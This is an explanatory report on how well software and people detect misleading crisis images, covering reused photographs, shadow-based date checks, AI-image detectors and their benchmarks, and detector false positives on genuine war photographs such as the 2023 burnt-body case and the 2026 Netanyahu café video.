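The researchers reported macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for misleading and truthful posts, on a scale of 0 to 100. Random guessing would score about 50.

| Test | TRENT | Best other system |
|---|---|---|
| All 557 test posts | 63.1 | 61.6 |
| The 120 posts whose notes at least 90% of raters found helpful | 70.8 | 68.3 |
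| Only evidence older than the post | 62.2 | 60.3 |
| Only older evidence, on posts from January to April 2025 | 60.1 | 58.7 |

The last row is the closest to a real crisis, when nobody has written fact-checks for the software to use yet. About half of the pages the searches found were newer than the post. A score of 60 is far too low for automatic labels or removals. But some of the errors come from the test's own labels. One note "corrected" a joke that a man behind a bulletproof screen looked frozen in an ice cube, so TRENT was marked wrong for accepting the post.

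Commercial models given the same passages did no better. Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 61.3 on the full test, and Grok 4 Fast, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each scored between 57 and 58. Several of these are smaller, faster versions, so the results don't show what the strongest models could do.

Web evidence helped less than one might expect. TRENT still scored 59.2 without it, and the searches found no relevant passage for 919 posts (16%). Bad evidence can also cause errors. One post mocked students at Columbia University for misspelling "Palestine", but the photograph showed a building at the University of Ottawa. The search found a partisan website repeating the claim about Columbia, and TRENT accepted the post. The same could easily happen in a disaster, when careless sites copy a false caption before anyone corrects it.

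Scores on older test sets are much higher, but they can be misleading. TRENT scored 92.5 on a version of NewsCLIPpings with added web evidence and 79.6 on VERITE, a set of about 1,000 examples from fact-checks. MUSE, a simple program that only measures how similar the post is to the search results, scored 90.0 and 80.5 on the same two sets, but 53.4 on the posts from X.

This is probably because the genuine pictures in NewsCLIPpings come from published articles. A search for the caption often finds the original article with the same picture, so a program can label a picture genuine whenever it finds a close copy. During a crisis, this shortcut would wrongly flag new genuine photographs that have not yet appeared in an article.

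### Checking the place and the time

Software can also check a story against physical clues in the picture, without needing an earlier copy. *Validating the Contextual Information of Outdoor Images for Photo Misuse Detection* (Li, Qu and colleagues, 2018) uses shadows to check the claimed time and place. Its example is footage of an April 2017 explosion in Baoding, China, which people reposted as an explosion in Xuzhou that June.

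The ImageGuard system estimates the sun's position twice. The first estimate uses an upright object, such as a lamppost, and its shadow. Perspective distorts their proportions in the picture, so the software corrects them using the camera's focal length and tilt. It then calculates the sun's angle h above the horizon from tan h = object height / shadow length, and the sun's compass direction from the direction of the shadow and the way the camera was facing.

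The second estimate comes from the claim. For latitude φ, the sun's height satisfies

sin h = sin δ sin φ + cos δ cos φ cos H.

The sun's declination, δ, varies with the date, from about −23.4° in late December to +23.4° in late June. The hour angle, H, is 15° for each hour before or after solar noon. At a latitude of 40° north, the noon sun stands at about 50° in late March, when a one-metre post casts a shadow of about 0.8 metres, and at about 27° in late December, when the shadow is about 2 metres. A spring photograph with a December caption would therefore fail the check.

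Li and colleagues tested ImageGuard on 200 phone photographs from 16 cities in China, Japan and the United States. They gave each photograph its true details and then false ones, changing the time of day, the date or the latitude. The system accepted a claim if the two estimates of the sun's height differed by no more than 5° and the combined difference in height and direction was no more than 9.4°. It caught 91.5% of the false claims and wrongly rejected 7.5% of the true ones. (The paper calls a genuine photograph a "positive", so its "false positives" are missed fakes.)

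These conditions were favourable because every photograph had a visible shadow and full camera data. Boididou and colleagues noted in 2017 that Twitter and Facebook stripped such data from uploaded pictures. Without a compass direction, the check can use only the sun's height. In Li and colleagues' test, the height-only check caught 77% of false claims and rejected 11% of true ones.

Other clues give a less precise idea of where or when a picture was taken. Snow or bright sunshine may conflict with weather records, and a distinctive ridge can be compared with a terrain map. Road signs and shopfronts may identify a street. Some newer systems search for such clues automatically, including DEFAME, which has a geolocation tool, according to *D-SECURE* (2026). But many clues fit more than one place or date. Li and colleagues give the examples of beaches, car parks and roadsides, which look alike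 in many places, and T-shirts, which suit much of the year. A confident guess about location can also be wrong, as Grok's was about the school in Minab.

### An old flood photograph

Suppose a resident of an English town photographs a flooded street under heavy cloud on 12 November 2019. The picture shows a stone bridge and a bakery. The river floods again on 14 November 2026, and somebody posts the old photograph with the caption "Bridge Street this morning", which gives the right place but the wrong date.

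| Method | If the web has an indexed copy from 2019 | If it has no earlier copy |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier using tweet and user features | Judges the wording and the account, so the old copy makes no difference | Same result |
| Caption agreement | Finds a good match, because the picture does show a flooded street | Same result |
| Web evidence | Can find the 2019 page and a conflict with "this morning" | Finds only reports of today's flood, which seem to support the caption |
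| Shadows | Has no shadow to measure under cloud | Same result |
| Landmarks | Confirm the place, which is correct | Confirm the place but not the date |

Software has a good chance of catching a real picture with a false story only if it searches for evidence and an old copy of the picture is available. In *Filtering Images Extracted from Social Media in the Response Phase* (2019), Barozzi, Ravi Shankar and colleagues built a filter for emergency mapping teams that discarded a picture if a reverse image search found it on a page older than the disaster. They warned that the filter would miss some old pictures, because copyright and privacy rules had taken many off the open web.

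Clear shadows wouldn't have helped much in this example, because the sun follows almost the same path on the same date every year. Between 12 and 14 November, its noon height changes by only about half a degree, well within ImageGuard's 5° limit. Floods often return in the same season, so an old flood picture may well have the right shadows for its new date.

A genuine photograph of Bridge Street from that morning could produce the same results as the right-hand column. Software that treated missing evidence as a sign of falsehood would flag a real picture a resident had just taken, but if it treated a good match with the caption and the news as proof, it would pass the old one. "Unknown" is the accurate answer, and a person would then need to look at the post. If the bakery closed in 2023, someone who lives there could spot the mistake immediately, but software would need a dated record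 of the change.

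## How well do detectors recognise AI-made images of real events?

An AI-generated picture of a flood has no earlier copy for a search engine to find, but the model that made it may have left traces in the pixels. AI-image detectors look for these traces or for other differences between generated pictures and photographs. The best detectors score about 95% on the image collections researchers usually use for testing. The same detectors score around 60% on fakes that people have shared as evidence of public events, compared with 50% for guessing.

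### Traces from the generator

Most of today's image generators finish with a decoder. Stable Diffusion, for example, starts with random noise on a small, compressed grid and removes the noise in steps. Its decoder then expands the grid into a full picture, producing many pixels from each grid point. This leaves faint regularities, which Cozzolino, Poggi and Verdoliva (2026), in *Understanding Why Foundation Models Work for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection*, describe as peaks at regular frequencies and an unusual amount of medium and fine detail.

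Many detectors are neural networks trained to tell photographs from generated pictures. Others put a picture through a generator's autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder compresses the picture and a decoder expands it again. A photograph changes slightly in this process, but a picture that came from the same decoder hardly changes. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) measures the change in three steps.

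1. The software cuts a piece of at most 256 × 256 pixels from the picture and makes a copy of it with the autoencoder.
2. An image encoder turns the piece and its copy into embeddings, a and b.
3. The score is −log(1 − cos(a, b)). With natural logarithms, a cosine of 0.90 gives a score of 2.3 and a cosine of 0.99 gives 4.6. A higher score means that the copy is closer to the original, so the picture is more likely to be AI-generated.

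When set to flag 5% of photographs, this test caught 94–100% of the pictures from four versions of Stable Diffusion, if it used each version's own decoder. With near-identical decoders, it caught only 7–42%. The makers of one version, SDXL, had released two slightly different decoders, and the test caught all of SDXL's pictures with one but only 7% with the other. During a crisis, a fact-checker rarely knows which program made a picture, let alone which release of its decoder was used.

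### Detectors built on pretrained encoders

Newer detectors start with a large image encoder already trained for general use, such as DINOv3, which learned from more than 1.6 billion web images. Engineers usually leave the encoder unchanged and train only a small classifier on its output, an embedding x. The classifier computes w · x + b, using weights w and a constant b learned in training, and flags the image if the result is above zero.

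Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *Simplicity Prevails*, trained a classifier to distinguish photographs from AI-made images, using AI examples from a single old generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. With DINOv3 as its encoder, the classifier averaged 94% balanced accuracy on four collections of images from social media and online communities. Ten of the 11 specialised detectors in the comparison scored between 52% and 64%, and the other scored 85%.

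Researchers disagree about the reason. Zhou and colleagues think the encoders learned to recognise AI images because their training data contained so many of them. A version of DINOv3 trained only on satellite pictures caught 12% of the fakes in one collection, while the web-trained version caught 90%. But the satellite version's training data also lacked ordinary photographs, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of training on AI images.

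Cozzolino and colleagues partly turned real photographs into noise and had a diffusion model rebuild them. The copies showed the same scenes, but the more the model rebuilt, the more strongly the detector scored them as fake, so it was not relying on obvious mistakes such as impossible shadows. It relied mainly on differences in broad and medium-sized patterns, which survive processing better than fine detail. Classifiers trained only on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 also recognised pictures from two very recent generators, which the encoders could not have seen in training. The encoders could still have learned general differences from older AI images and applied them to newer ones.

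### Models that answer in words

Engineers make a forensic multimodal model by further training a general one on real and fake images, often with written explanations of what is wrong with each fake. One such model, DeepVRM, also feeds measurements of low-level traces into a middle layer.

General multimodal models, such as Gemini and GPT, have no special training for this task, but a user can give one a picture and ask whether it is real. The model may recognise a building, read a caption or identify the pictured event as one that never happened. A trace detector can't do any of these. The model can also explain its verdict, although a plausible explanation doesn't prove that it reached the verdict that way.

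### What sharing does to the traces

Most of the generator's traces are in the fine detail, much of which JPEG compression discards. Resizing blends neighbouring pixels, so the generator's regular patterns no longer line up with the grid that produced them. A screenshot often does both, because the phone redraws the picture to fit its screen and saves a new file. A photograph of a screen also adds the noise of a real camera to the fake image.

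Pandey found that shrinking images to three-quarters of their size and saving them at JPEG quality 75 reduced the recall of detectors trained on autoencoder traces by 19 to 23 percentage points. A mild blur reduced it by up to 27 points. A detector that used DINOv3's general features lost at most 8 points.

Processing can also cause false positives. Pandey set the thresholds to flag 5% of unprocessed photographs. After JPEG compression alone, the trace detectors flagged 15–19% of genuine photographs. An older method, AEROBLADE, flagged 48% of slightly blurred ones, because a blurred photograph has little fine detail for the autoencoder to lose and so comes out almost unchanged. Out-of-focus phone pictures taken in a hurry could be wrongly flagged for the same reason.

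Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*, tested how actual sharing affects detection. Their RRDataset has 10,000 genuine images and 10,000 AI-generated ones. Six in ten show subjects such as war, disasters, politics and public health, and the genuine ones among these come from Reuters, the Red Cross and similar sources. The researchers sent every image two to six times through messaging and social apps, including WhatsApp, Telegram, Facebook and X. They also recaptured each image by scanning a printout or photographing a printout, a screen or a projection.

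The table shows five of the 27 systems they tested, plus the DINOv3 classifier, which Zhou and colleagues later tested on the same collection. Each cell gives recall, then the false-positive rate, both in per cent.

| System | Original files | Sent through apps | Recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT (trace detector) | 94 / 4 | 93 / 5 | 64 / 4 |
| DIRE (trace detector) | 90 / 2 | 90 / 2 | 1 / 1 |
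| SAFE (trace detector) | 98 / 12 | 1 / 1 | 2 / 1 |
| AIDE (traces and pretrained encoder) | 79 / 21 | 75 / 21 | 76 / 17 |
| DINOv3 classifier | 93 / 5 | 71 / 2 | 65 / 4 |
| GPT-4o (general multimodal model) | 96 / 7 | 79 / 10 | 69 / 23 |

SAFE caught the most fakes among the original files, but once images had been shared, it labelled almost all of them real, which also lowered its false-positive rate. GPT-4o, by contrast, wrongly flagged 23% of genuine images after they were recaptured. AIDE lost little accuracy after sharing or recapture, but it was already wrong about a fifth of the time on the original files.

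### Why small edits escape

If someone uses a generative model to add a fire of 200 × 200 pixels to a photograph of 1,600 × 1,200 pixels, the fire takes up about 2% of the picture. The street, the people and the sky around it may all be authentic. If the detector shrinks the picture to 224 × 224 pixels before examining it, the fire covers only about 28 × 37 pixels.

Encoder-based detectors usually classify an image from one summary of the whole picture. If that summary were a simple average over 256 patches, editing five of them could shift it by only about 2% of the difference between an authentic patch and a fake one. Zhou and colleagues think this dilution explains why their classifiers caught only about 45–62% of images in which a diffusion model had changed one area.

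Some editing tools pass the whole photograph through an autoencoder, which leaves traces everywhere and makes the edit easier to detect. Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026) found in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts* that many detectors react to these traces rather than to the edited area, so they can miss an edit that leaves the rest of the photograph untouched.

Traces of AI processing across a whole picture don't prove that anyone changed the scene. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, a detector named DDA flagged almost all photographs that had only been passed through Stable Diffusion 2's autoencoder, while the DINOv3 classifier flagged 8%. DDA correctly detected AI processing, but labelling those photographs false would have been wrong.

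### Testing on fakes that people really shared

The most relevant test is *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026). The researchers started with news events and misleading claims, then looked for the AI images that had circulated with them. Most earlier collections took their AI images directly from generators or from accounts that openly post AI work. *WildAIGC-Bench* contains 600 AI-generated or AI-edited images and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects. Public affairs and conflict is the largest category in both groups, though the collection also includes sport, fashion and openly disclosed advertising.

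Automated searches of news sites, fact-checks and social posts found candidate pictures, and GPT gave each a provisional label. Human reviewers then checked every label against evidence specific to that picture. They accepted an admission by its creator, a comparison with the original photograph, a visible generator mark or a published investigation. Some of those investigations relied on SynthID, Google's invisible watermark. The reviewers dropped pictures with insufficient evidence, and nobody used an AI-image detector to choose which pictures to include. A genuine photograph with a false caption didn't count as an AI image.

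Yu and colleagues tested 24 systems on these images, after cropping out any surrounding text and app buttons. The table gives the average for each group and the results of some individual systems, in per cent.

| System | Recall | False-positive rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average of 10 visual detectors** | 27.6 | 11.6 | 58.0 |
| B-Free | 36.3 | 3.1 | 66.6 |
| PE-518 | 22.8 | 1.7 | 60.6 |
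| PGC | 15.5 | 14.6 | 50.5 |
| **Average of 6 forensic multimodal models** | 38.7 | 17.8 | 60.4 |
| UniGenDet | 45.0 | 9.6 | 67.7 |
| FakeVLM | 66.5 | 49.5 | 58.5 |
| **Average of 8 general multimodal models** | 51.9 | 5.6 | 73.1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 60.0 | 1.6 | 79.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.3 | 3.1 | 77.1 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 40.5 | 1.7 | 69.4 |

Gemini ranked first, but it missed 240 of the 600 AI images and wrongly flagged 10 of the 638 photographs. FakeVLM caught the most AI images only because it flagged so many pictures, including almost half of the photographs. PGC flagged 93 AI images and 93 photographs, which is little better than guessing. The general models ran with their reasoning switched off or set low, and several were smaller, faster versions, so their scores may understate what such models can do.

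For 222 of the AI images (37%), at least three-quarters of the 24 systems gave the label "real". Eight images were labelled real by all 24. Sixteen systems gave that label to an invented aerial view of a hurricane-damaged hospital in Jamaica, and 20 gave it to an image of a real Mumbai flyover with an added bus. Someone had also used AI to sharpen low-resolution footage, which gave a person facial details that the recording didn't contain, and 23 systems labelled the result real.

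Yu and colleagues paired each visual detector with each general model and flagged a picture if either one did. Balanced accuracy improved in only 35 of the 80 pairs. The typical pair caught about 9 percentage points more AI images than the general model alone, but also wrongly flagged about 9 points more photographs.

### The fall from earlier benchmarks

Yu and colleagues built PE-518 themselves by further training an existing encoder on three public collections. It averaged 95% balanced accuracy on eight earlier benchmarks, but scored 61% on WildAIGC-Bench. One of the eight benchmarks came from a collection also used to train PE-518, but the average without it is still 94%. The scores of all ten visual detectors fell by between 5 and 36 percentage points, and those of all six forensic models also fell. The general models weren't tested on the earlier benchmarks, so the same comparison can't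 be made for them.

Adjusting the threshold wouldn't solve the problem, because PE-518's scores barely separate fakes from photographs on WildAIGC-Bench. It gave a randomly chosen fake a higher score than a randomly chosen photograph only 57% of the time, compared with about 99% on the earlier benchmarks.

Yu and colleagues attribute the fall to a combination of realistic pictures, local edits and damage from online sharing. Damage from sharing can't be the main cause for PE-518, which scored 91% on RRDataset, a dataset that includes pictures sent through apps and recaptured. Selection probably matters more, because people pass on AI pictures that look like press photographs, and fact-checkers write about the ones that others believed. A random sample from a generator contains many pictures that are less convincing.

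Earlier benchmarks can also contain accidental clues. Pandey found that every genuine photograph in Chameleon, a widely used collection of online images, was 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 AI images was. A program that checked only the width would catch 99.99% of the fakes with no false positives. But most detectors resize pictures before examining them, and removing the clue lowered the scores of those Pandey tested by less than 4 points.

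Even without such clues, AI images are easier to detect in a curated test. *Findings of the Counter Turing Test* (Roy, Imanpour and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition that used photographs of everyday scenes and AI pictures generated from the same captions. The best of ten teams reached an F1 score of 0.83. Roy and colleagues called telling the two apart "a tractable problem", but that conclusion doesn't carry over to fakes in the news.

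### Edits beside their originals

Twenty of the AI-edited images in WildAIGC-Bench are paired with the original photograph. A system passed a pair only if it flagged the edit and accepted the original as real. Gemini passed 8 of the 20 pairs, more than any other system, and PE-518 passed none. On 17 pairs, most systems accepted both images.

One pair shows a shopfront in China. According to a local news report, someone had removed two parked vehicles from the photograph and submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard had been cleared. No system classified both the original and the edited version correctly. Everything still visible in the edited picture looks normal, and only someone who had the original or knew the street would realise that anything was missing.

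Three of the visual detectors gave the edited version the higher score in 14 of the 20 pairs, when chance would give about 10. They may pick up a weak signal, but the two pictures' scores rarely fell on opposite sides of the threshold.

### Clues outside the picture

For 126 of the AI images, Yu and colleagues kept both the post as they found it and a crop showing only the picture. Cropping raised the visual detectors' average recall by 5 percentage points, probably because the picture filled more of the frame. It raised the forensic models' recall by almost as much, but lowered the general models' recall by about 13 points. GPT-5.6-sol's recall fell from 62% to 34%.

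Those models had been using the material around the image. For example, GPT rejected a post about a train because it showed the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the cropped picture as plausible news footage. The general models' scores fell by an average of 45 points on the 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and text about the claim, but did not fall on the 35 posts where it removed neither. Some of their success therefore came from cues that anyone trying to deceive people can crop out.

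Checks that use knowledge of events and places are harder to defeat by cropping the image. Yu and colleagues removed the generator's visible mark from an AI-generated picture of the Hollywood sign on fire, then gave the picture to several models. Kimi flagged it, citing irregular letters and flames as well as the fact that the real sign hadn't burned in the Los Angeles wildfires of January 2025. GPT assessed only the scene's appearance, found the firelight, smoke and terrain consistent, and answered "real".

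Kimi's argument resembles a fact-checker's and still works on compressed images, but it depends on the model's training data covering how the event turned out. The training data of a model finished in 2024 can't show whether the sign burned in 2025, and no model's training data can include what burned this morning. The same reasoning could also lead a model to reject a genuine photograph of something that its training data doesn't cover or makes seem unlikely. Information about places stays accurate for longer. Gemini flagged a picture of a flooded Disney World because the layout didn't match the real park, and that check would work for a flood on any date.

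### What WildAIGC-Bench leaves out

An image could enter the collection only if somebody had documented how it was made or altered, so fakes that nobody exposed are missing. Those may well be harder to detect. The training data of some general models may also have included well-known fakes or articles debunking them, which Yu and colleagues acknowledge could affect the results. The sources are uneven, with 131 of the 600 AI images coming from one fact-checking site, Lead Stories.

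The photographs are a more favourable sample than a crisis would provide. Of the 638, 378 came from the websites of two broadcasters, ABC in Australia and ABC News in the United States. Professional pictures on a news site have usually been compressed and reshared less than a bystander's phone photograph forwarded through several WhatsApp groups. The low false-positive rates may not hold for forwarded photographs, especially given how recapture affected GPT-4o in RRDataset.

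The researchers also chose the mix of fake and genuine images in the collection. Nearly half are AI-made, so a system's precision would be far higher on this collection than on a platform where most pictures are genuine.

### How well people do

People are not a reliable backup for automated detectors. The International AI Safety Report (2026) cites studies in which people often did no better than chance at spotting deepfakes. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) reports an online test in which 165 people judged portraits and were right 54% of the time. Pavão had picked the most realistic results from several attempts with Midjourney, so the figure applies to hard cases. Participants came mainly through personal and professional networks and were probably more familiar with AI than most people. They took about seven seconds per picture, and slower answers tended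 to be more accurate.

Li and colleagues ran a larger study with RRDataset. They randomly assigned 192 people to judge images of everyday scenes or of subjects such as war, disasters and politics. Participants had a good screen and no time limit, but couldn't search the web. They took one test, looked at a couple of extra examples, then took a second test. As before, the first number in each cell is the percentage of AI images they caught, and the second is the percentage of genuine images they wrongly called AI.

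| Group and test | Original files | Sent through apps | Recaptured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday scenes, first test | 65 / 18 | 47 / 28 | 42 / 17 |
| War, disasters and politics, first test | 46 / 16 | 23 / 21 | 29 / 35 |
| War, disasters and politics, second test | 59 / 20 | 42 / 18 | 38 / 13 |

In the first test, people who saw war and disaster pictures that had been through apps could hardly tell the fakes from genuine photographs, labelling 23% of the fakes and 21% of the genuine photographs as AI. With recaptured pictures, they labelled genuine photographs as AI more often than fakes. People did better in the second test, but by then everyone had practised on 120 images, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement.

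Longer training may help more. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) reports an experiment in which US government analysts became better at telling AI images from real ones after a 30-minute session with an expert, who showed them patterns in 50 AI images and seven real ones.

Li and colleagues also asked participants which answer they leaned towards when they couldn't decide. In the everyday group, 70% said they would choose "AI", as did 89% of the group that saw war, disasters and politics. Yet the second group had accepted more than half of the fakes in every column of the first test. People may not judge pictures the way they say they do when unsure, or they may have felt sure about many of the fakes they accepted. If they do lean towards "AI" during a war, they will reject some genuine pictures.

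## How often are genuine crisis photographs called fake?

For NewsGuard, Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez (2026) tested five publicly available AI image detectors on 15 authentic photographs from the Iran war, in *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users*. Of the 75 verdicts, 10 (13.3%) wrongly labelled a photograph "AI-generated". The photographs came from Reuters, The Associated Press, Google Earth and other credible sources. The testers used each tool's free or cheapest version and counted a score of 50% or more as a verdict of "AI-generated".

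They also made two altered versions of each photograph with ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok. For the light edit, they asked for better lighting and a blurred background. For the heavy edit, they asked for changes that altered the meaning, such as a missile hitting a ship or a different country's flags. The table shows how many of the 15 pictures in each set the tools flagged.

| Tool | Genuine | Lightly edited | Heavily edited |
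|---|---|---|---|
| ScamAI | 6 | 14 | 12 |
| ZeroGPT | 3 | 12 | 14 |
| AI or Not | 1 | 13 | 15 |
| Hive | 0 | 4 | 9 or 11 |
| Sightengine | 0 | 4 | 5 |

Hive's last figure is uncertain because the article gives it as both nine images and 73.33%. Nine of 15 images is 60%, and 73.33% would be 11 images. Either way, Hive caught fewer heavy edits than ScamAI did.

Hive and Sightengine flagged none of the genuine photographs, but they missed more of the heavy edits. AI or Not flagged one genuine photograph and missed no heavy edits, but it also flagged 13 of the light edits. Anyone who took its flag to mean "false" would have dismissed 14 of 30 photographs that still showed what had happened, compared with 4 of 30 for Hive. ScamAI did worse than AI or Not on both the genuine and the heavily edited pictures. It classified 21 of those 30 correctly, or 70%, while the accuracy given on its website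 is 95.3%.

The companies also disagree about which images their tools should flag. ScamAI's co-founder, Dennis Ng, said his tool would flag a real photograph if it detected an AI filter. Sightengine's founder, David Lissmyr, said its base model was meant for fully generated or heavily edited images. On 35 of the 45 pictures, at least one tool gave a different result from the rest.

The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) seems more reassuring about genuine pictures. In over 1,000 scans, more than a dozen detectors and chatbots did better on real images than on fakes. NewsGuard's five tools showed the same pattern and correctly classified 87% of the genuine photographs and 75% of the heavy edits. The newspaper found that most detectors missed AI edits to real photographs, whereas three of NewsGuard's five tools caught at least 12 of 15. NewsGuard's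 edits may have been easier to detect because chatbots often redraw the whole picture.

### What 15 photographs can show

With only 15 photographs, each tool's false-positive rate is very uncertain. The exact binomial 95% confidence intervals are 16–68% for ScamAI, 4–48% for ZeroGPT, 0.2–32% for AI or Not, and 0–22% for both Hive and Sightengine. A tool that wrongly flagged one crisis photograph in ten would still flag none of the 15 about a fifth of the time (0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21).

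ScamAI probably does call genuine photographs fake more often than Hive. The two tools disagreed on six genuine photographs, and ScamAI was wrong every time. If they were equally likely to make mistakes, the same tool would be wrong in all six disagreements only about 3% of the time. The gap between AI or Not and Hive is a single photograph, which could easily be chance.

The 13.3% average also depends heavily on which tools NewsGuard chose. Without ScamAI, it would be 6.7% (4 wrong verdicts in 60). In the larger test by Yu and colleagues, which included 638 genuine photographs, false-positive rates ranged from 1.4% to 49.5% across 24 systems, so no single rate describes AI detectors as a group.

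### Why crisis photographs set detectors off

ZeroGPT's chief executive, Rawad Baroud, told NewsGuard that resizing, compression, unusual lighting, high contrast and blur can cause false positives, and that conflict photographs often have several of these features. Ng and the head of AI or Not also mentioned low image quality. The companies have an interest in blaming the pictures, but independent tests support part of their explanation.

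The evidence is strongest for blur. Pandey trained a detector on genuine photographs and on copies of them that had been through an autoencoder, which makes a picture slightly smoother. A detector trained this way can learn to treat smoothness as a sign of fakery. To prevent this, he added blurred genuine photographs to the training set, labelled as real. The detector then flagged 4% of blurred genuine photographs in one test collection as fake, compared with 40% when trained without those examples. The version trained without them also caught about 9 percentage points more fakes, so a developer who looked only at the share of fakes caught would have chosen it.

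Smoke and dust may cause the same problem, since they hide fine detail much as blur does, but Pandey didn't test them separately.

The effect of compression is harder to isolate. In *Fusion Under Component Failure*, Singh, Verma and colleagues (2026) found a link between compression and errors in a system that combined several detectors. But the real and generated faces in their main collection had such different compression settings that a program could separate them by reading the file header. A detector trained on such a collection could learn to recognise compression instead of AI generation.

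They also found false positives unrelated to the picture's appearance. Their system combined five scores from three detectors, and some detectors failed on damaged files or unsupported colour formats. When four scores were missing and the fifth indicated a real picture, the system reported a 99.85% probability that the picture was AI-generated, because its final stage had not been trained to handle missing scores. On some Apple computers, a software fault silently removed three of the scores, and one document received an AI probability of 100% on one run and 2% on another.

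### The photograph of a burnt body

In October 2023, a wrong result from an AI-image detector reached millions of people. On 12 October, five days after Hamas attacked Israel, the Israeli prime minister's office posted three photographs on X that it said showed babies killed in the attack. The American commentator Ben Shapiro shared one of a charred body. Jackson Hinkle, a critic of Israel with a large following, replied with a screenshot showing that the detector AI or Not had labelled the photograph AI-generated.

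404 Media's *AI Images Detectors Are Being Used to Discredit the Real Horrors* reports that AI or Not gave the same answer when the site's journalist tried it. Four other detectors found that the photograph was not AI-generated. AI or Not labelled the other two photographs real, one of which showed the same body from another angle.

Hany Farid, a forensics specialist at Berkeley, examined the photograph for 404 Media. He pointed to a straight table leg and a well-formed screw, which image generators of the time often drew badly. The shadows of a man's fingers, a sheet and what looked like a gurney were consistent with an overhead light. Farid's own classifiers also labelled the picture real, but he regarded them as only one part of the examination, saying, "You can't just push a button to get an answer." He concluded that no part of the picture was AI-generated, but he couldn't tell what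 it showed or when it was taken.

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, repeated the test with two copies of the photograph. ADL's *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)* reports that AI or Not labelled the copy from the prime minister's account as AI-generated and a copy from Google image search as human-made. Two people could therefore test different copies of the same photograph and post genuine screenshots showing opposite results. A YouTuber, James Klüg, posted the opposite result to Hinkle's. His post had 156,000 impressions when ADL checked, while Hinkle's had more than 22 million.

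AI or Not later changed its verdict to "inconclusive". Hnatiuk (2023), in *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline*, quotes the company's explanation that someone had compressed the photograph and blurred a name tag. Blurring a name tag protects the person's identity, so a responsible edit may have contributed to the false positive. The New York Times' *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way* (2023) adds that the company refined its detector afterwards.

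Someone on the message board 4chan also posted a picture of a puppy in the same setting and claimed it was the original from which Israel had made the fake. According to Hnatiuk, Farid's team found that the puppy picture was the generated one.

Corrections didn't reach every record of the case. *AI-Generated Image Shared as War Propaganda in Israel-Hamas Conflict* (2023), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor, still has a machine-written summary that describes the photograph as AI-generated and "confirmed as fake by detection tools". ADL found that some Community Notes on X supported the claim that the photograph was AI-generated, while others rejected it.

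### Netanyahu in the café

The same thing happened in March 2026 with a video of Benjamin Netanyahu joking about rumours of his death. After he gave a televised briefing on 12 March, people cited a misleading still that seemed to show six fingers on one of his hands as proof that the briefing was AI-generated and that he was dead. On 15 March he posted the video, filmed in a café near Jerusalem, and in it he also held up both hands.

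Users then uploaded the clip to Hive, which gave it a 96.9% probability of being AI-generated, and some presented this result as evidence of his death. NewsGuard thinks a filter or light edit that slightly blurred the background probably caused the high score. Hive didn't respond to NewsGuard's questions.

Investigators had better evidence than a detector score. In *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, Tuquero (2026) notes that the café had posted its own pictures of the visit. She also matched beams and shelves in the video to footage of the café from September 2025. Farid's company, GetReal Security, found no sign of AI in the picture or sound, though two researchers at Northwestern University got mixed results.

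WITNESS, a human rights organisation that specialises in video, sent the clip to three independent teams of experts. Chowdhury (2026), in *Is The Israeli PM Alive?*, reports that none of them found significant evidence of AI manipulation. Some of their tools had flagged the area around the coffee cup, but the experts attributed this to the sharp contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought the phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background and smoothed his skin. If so, an ordinary camera setting may have triggered Hive's false positive.

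The argument continued despite the evidence. Netanyahu posted another video on 16 March, and people claimed that a ring on his finger disappeared partway through. The OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) lists the café clip as a suspected deepfake.

### How many flags are wrong?

A false-positive rate of 1% or 2% sounds harmless, but genuine photographs usually far outnumber fakes. If p is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

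precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F).

The table applies this to 10,000 crisis images, using the rates Yu and colleagues measured. Here "fake" means AI-generated or AI-edited, so an old photograph with a false caption counts as genuine.

| System | Share of fakes | Fakes flagged | Fakes missed | Real photographs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (R = 60%, F = 1.57%) | 2% | 120 | 80 | 154 | 44% |
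| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30% | 1,800 | 1,200 | 110 | 94% |
| Average visual detector (R = 27.6%, F = 11.6%) | 2% | 55 | 145 | 1,137 | 5% |
| Average visual detector | 30% | 828 | 2,172 | 812 | 50% |

When 2% of the images are fake, even Gemini, the most accurate system in that test, flags more real photographs than fakes, and the average visual detector flags about 20 real photographs for each fake it catches. Most flags are wrong whenever the share of images that are fake is below F / (R + F), where F is the share of real photographs flagged and R is the share of fakes caught. That threshold is about 2.5% for Gemini and 30% for the average visual detector.

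Gemini's false-positive rate is estimated from 10 errors in 638 photographs. The 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.8–2.9%, so the estimate of 154 wrong flags has a range of about 75 to 280. Photographs from the same web page tend to be alike, so the true uncertainty is larger.

Nobody knows what share of crisis images AI has made or altered. The news agency AFP had published more than 500 debunks about the Iran war by April 2026, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports that a fifth to a quarter of them involved AI. In the first weeks of the Israel–Hamas war, Poynter (2023) found that the vast majority of debunked pictures and videos were real footage from other places or times. Both findings cover only items that fact-checkers had already found to be false or misleading, so the share of AI fakes among all images posted is probably much lower.

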